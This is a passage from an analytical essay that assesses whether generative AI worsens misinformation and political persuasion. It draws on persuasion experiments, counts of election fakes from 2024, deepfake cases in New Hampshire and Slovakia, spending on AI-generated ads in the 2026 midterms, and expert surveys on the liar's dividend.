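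The 2026 study is also relevant to the word "mainly" in step 4. The AI models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The advantage apparently came from producing many claims quickly. Making text easier to produce can therefore make a speaker more persuasive in conversation, which makes it hard to distinguish greater ease from a new capability.

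### Who would choose to listen

The people in these experiments had signed up for studies and, at least in the British ones, were paid. Those in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Outside a study, a campaign must get people to start such a conversation and keep them in it. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck in 2025, though their participants stayed for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two without losing their fee.

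Suppose a campaign persuades 2 in every 100 voters to talk to its chatbot. If each moves by 12.9 points, the average shift across all voters is about a quarter of a point. Ten months later, when 1.9 points of each person's shift remain, the average is about 0.04 points. The people who agree to talk may also be the campaign's existing supporters, who have less room to move towards its position. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues list that as a question for future research.

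People also take account of who is talking. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an American experiment with 2,144 participants in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's views on economics. It was less persuasive when participants had first read a warning that it had learned from sources favouring the opposing party. Wary learning predicts this result, which suggests that an openly partisan chatbot would be less persuasive than a neutral-looking one.

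The popularity of neutral-looking chatbots is a difficulty for the sceptics. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Someone who asks one to explain a tax proposal may get a misleading answer without having sought misinformation. If the company behind the chatbot, or a government that controls the company, decided to favour one side, it would already have an audience. The first two steps of the argument offer little reassurance here, because they concern people who choose sources by what they want to believe.

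This is a reason to reconsider the fourth fear, which Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside. They noted that GPT-4 avoided many of the mistakes of earlier models. But newer models are not always more accurate when their task is to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims about 13 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

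### Does AI text suit existing demand better?

In five preregistered experiments in 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that ChatGPT has human-like content biases. This suggests another way AI might do more than cut costs. A propagandist using such a model would get gripping text without asking for it, and might satisfy existing demand better than before.

Later work complicates the finding. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), by a team at the University of Bordeaux, raises the possibility that biases too small to notice in one text will grow as models rewrite one another's output. This matters more now that so much online text comes from AI. In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains, however, most of the change came at the first step. Another study, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, found that the emotional tone of ChatGPT's versions stayed stable.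 This may be compatible with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's result. They counted which details of the original survived, while in the later study 1,068 people rated whole stories, including any new material. A model could keep the unpleasant details and still add enough other material to leave the overall mood unchanged.

DC Weekly's articles dealt much more with guns and crime after its operators adopted AI, even when Wack and colleagues allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. This hints at a bias towards threats outside the laboratory, especially as the operators also used AI to score which articles were worth rewriting. But they had switched to different sources at the same time, including Fox News, and may have wanted more crime stories.

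Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 91,452 misleading posts that X users had flagged through Community Notes, and found that the AI-generated ones were more often about entertaining subjects. This resembles Acerbi's earlier description of online fake news as closer to urban legend than to propaganda. But to show that AI text meets demand better than human writing, researchers would need to compare how far similar false stories by humans and by AI spread. The closest evidence is from the DC Weekly survey, in which the switch to AI did not make readers less willing to share the articles.

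## Elections since 2024 as a test

According to step 5 of the argument, generative AI will not greatly worsen misinformation. Elections can test this prediction because candidates and foreign governments have strong reasons to mislead voters, and journalists and fact-checkers watch closely for fakes. Nearly half of the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT and the first good image generators reached the public.

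### The forecasts for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's annual *Global Risks Report*, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts and policymakers, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years. The forum gave AI as a large part of the reason. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote. Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023) reported that Nancy Gibbs, who directed a Harvard centre on media and politics, expected history to remember 2024 as the first AI election. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in his half of Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024) that AI fakes would definitely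 affect the American election, but that nobody knew by how much.

Some of these forecasts are much easier to test than others. Farid's would be correct if a fake changed a handful of votes, and Gibbs's would be correct if campaigns used AI a lot. Only Jourová described an effect large enough to be hard to miss.

The sceptics had also stated their view before the voting. Simon, Altay and Mercier called the fears overblown in their 2023 paper, and Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* noted that, after a year of predictions of a "disinformation nightmare", AI had not changed the information landscape as much as people expected.

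The specific claims about AI and elections come from Acerbi's colleagues, but he has commented on the political effects of the internet in general. In October 2025 he wrote in his newsletter that he was not convinced by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who blamed the internet for the populist wave of recent years. A week later he agreed with the philosopher Dan Williams that social media give people too much democracy, not too little. Both remarks fit Acerbi's view that people bring their opinions to the media they use.

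### What fact-checkers and researchers counted

The fullest sceptical review of AI misinformation in the 2024 elections is *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay by Simon and Altay (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They gathered figures from fact-checkers, platforms and academics in several countries.

| Place | What people counted | How much involved AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
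| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | examples collected by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| United Kingdom | viral AI fakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | viral AI fakes in both elections together | 11 cases |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | misinformation that fact-checkers identified | under 1% |

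Most of the misleading content used older methods, such as real photographs with false captions, invented quotations and plain lies. "We didn't need AI for misinformation in the Indian elections," said Ritu Kapur, an Indian media entrepreneur, because politicians supplied plenty. Indian campaigns used AI heavily, but largely for ordinary purposes such as translating speeches. The Alan Turing Institute, which counted the British and European cases, found no evidence that these had meaningfully affected the results. American intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

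These figures have two weaknesses. They count items rather than viewers, so a fake seen by millions counts the same as one seen by fifty. They also include only items that someone recognised as involving AI. A cloned voice or a strange picture is easier to recognise than a paragraph written by a chatbot, so the counts probably miss most AI text.

### Why campaigns struggle to change votes

Simon and Altay would expect little effect even if many more fakes had circulated, mainly because professional campaigns achieve so little with enormous budgets. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections. Yet in 2017 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They found the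 same average in nine experiments of their own. In a later study, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, which changed turnout slightly. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

Simon and Altay's explanation is close to Acerbi's account of wary learning. Most voters have long-standing party loyalties and get their news from a few sources they trust. New information usually changes their views a little, and the change rarely lasts. Repeating a claim does less to make people believe it than laboratory studies of the "illusory truth effect" suggest. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them but Democrats less likely.

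This is strong evidence about familiar candidates in general elections, where most voters can rely on a party label. It is weaker evidence about primaries and obscure local races, where voters have less information. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available, but they see no reason why it would have more influence there than other content. Giving voters false instructions can also affect an election without changing anyone's political views.

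### New Hampshire and Slovakia

On the eve of New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, voters received a recorded call in an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice, urging them to "save your vote" for the general election. Biden was not on the ballot, and his supporters had organised a write-in campaign. A political operative later admitted to commissioning the call. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). Tech Policy Press puts its reach at up to 20,000 voters. Biden won the primary, but his win doesn't show how many of his supporters stayed at home.

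The case is awkward for an argument based on demand, because the people who answered the phone had not gone looking for misinformation and the voice seemed to belong to a politician whom many of them trusted. But a good impressionist could have recorded the same message, and AI did not provide the list of telephone numbers or the means of calling them that the operation still needed.

The best-known European case is from Slovakia, where a fake recording that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral two days before the parliamentary election in September 2023. His pro-Russian opponent won, and some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Simon and Altay consider the recording's effect unclear. They think distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia probably explain both why it spread and why the opponent won.

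This reading is reasonable, and it applies the idea of demand to an actual election. But the clip could also have moved a small number of undecided voters in a country already receptive to it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare voters who heard the recording with similar voters who didn't, which is hard to arrange when a clip goes viral two days before a vote.

### The 2026 midterms

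Since 2024, political parties have themselves become prominent users of AI-made images. *A new face of political advertising?* (2025) examined what the main German parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the six weeks before the 2025 federal election. The far-right Alternative for Germany used far more AI-made images than the others. Most of them looked like photographs, and many had no clear label.

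US campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. By mid-October, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 ads that were at least partly AI-made, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

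A campaign can use AI in an ad without disclosing it and still mislead no one, for example by drawing a cartoon or replacing stock footage of a factory. Nearly half of American states require campaigns to disclose AI in election content, but these laws cover "materially deceptive" material, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026). Other ads were closer to deepfakes. A *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) describes Republican ads that used AI to show opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton. Such a picture may show a meeting that never happened, even if the political link it suggests is a matter of opinion.

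The spending figures also don't show that the ads worked. They measure the supply of ads, and campaigns would probably have spent much of the money on conventional ads without AI. To measure an effect, researchers would have to show AI-made and conventional ads to comparable groups of voters and compare how the groups voted.

If $187 million is more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, campaigns spent only about $60,000 on AI-generated ads in that cycle. So 2024 was a weak test of what AI can do in advertising, because hardly anyone used it. Simon and Altay recognise that limited use also limited the possible effects.

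By October, advertisers had spent an average of about $620,000 on each of the 220 ads, which also supports one of the sceptics' arguments. If showing an ad costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, making it cheaply removes only a small part of the cost of reaching voters. But that cost is less of an obstacle to advertisers who already have the money. Simon and Altay expect established news outlets to avoid misleading uses of AI because exposure would ruin their reputations, but many campaigns evidently did not think AI-made ads would ruin theirs.

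### What an election can and can't rule out

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, it would have left traces, such as gaps between polls and results. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones. That seems right, but an effect too small for polls to detect can still decide an election. If fakes persuaded one voter in 200 to switch between the two candidates, the gap between them would change by one percentage point. Polls often miss by more than that, and some elections are decided by less. Slow effects would be even harder to find, especially now that platforms give independent researchers less access to their data.

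The warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. Simon and Altay themselves acknowledge that alarm about AI may have done some good by making people vigilant and putting pressure on technology companies. A quiet election year is therefore weaker evidence that the fears were overblown than it would have been without the two years of warnings before it.

The technology has also changed. In the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026, chatbots moved opinions much more than political ads usually do, though mostly among volunteers who had agreed to talk to a chatbot. Hendrix (2026) points out in *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections* that millions of people now use chatbots to look up information about elections. In the surveys that Simon and Altay cite, only 5% of people had used generative AI for the latest news in 2024, and 7% in 2025. Olejnik (2026) writes in *Weaponising AI* that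 persuasion by AI is "already affecting electoral politics" because language models can produce plausible, authoritative-sounding information in large volumes. But Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* maintains that AI is nowhere near skewing election results. The 2024 counts and the midterm spending figures can't settle this disagreement because they don't cover private conversations with chatbots.

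AI can also do harm in elections without changing votes. The Turing Institute found no effect on results, but it did find people using AI to stir up hatred against politicians. Simon and Altay are particularly concerned about fake nude images of women in public life, which may drive some women out of politics. These images can do harm without a large or persuadable audience, so low demand for misinformation doesn't protect against them.

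### When real evidence looks fake

Another objection is that the main damage comes from doubt rather than false belief. Alberto Fernandez Gibaja of International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy, told the podcast Inside Geneva that the problem would be the liar's dividend, not the fake content itself, because "everything can be denied".

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake photographs of a large crowd at an airport. Other people argued that the crowd should have been reflected in the side of her plane. The crowd was real, and the plane was angled away from it, as the Atlantic Council (2024) explained. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures.

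Sceptics reply, as they did in 2023, that such denials depend more on trust in the politician than on technology. Simon and Altay add that no systematic research has yet shown that blaming AI is widely effective. They also expect people who become unsure what is real to rely more on sources they trust.

The crowd photographs fit this reply, because witnesses could refute the claim within hours. A secret recording of a private meeting would be a harder test, because only the people in the room would know whether it was genuine, and they might have reasons to lie. General distrust is also a problem. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after learning the videos were fake. If this effect is widespread, AI could do harm even if few people believe any particular falsehood. Alarm about fakes may add to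 the distrust, as Acerbi and Altay have argued about misinformation in general.

Experts on disinformation worry more about this confusion than about most other risks. For *On the same page?* (2026), Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues surveyed 47 academics, 29 fact-checkers and 16 journalists in a European network that advises on disinformation policy, between January and May 2025. Ninety per cent agreed that AI-generated disinformation will cause confusion about what is real, and 69% that it will undermine democratic debate. They were less sure that it will disrupt political decision-making, with 32% neither agreeing nor disagreeing. The journalists were significantly more likely than the others to think that people will stop believing what they see.

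Most of the same experts also agreed that AI-generated disinformation is part of the moral panic that tends to surround new technologies, although 33% disagreed. So many of them accept much of the sceptics' argument and still expect harm. Their answers are opinions, and people who work on disinformation may be inclined to take it seriously. But the experts answered after the 2024 elections, when they knew that the predicted surge in fakes had not happened.
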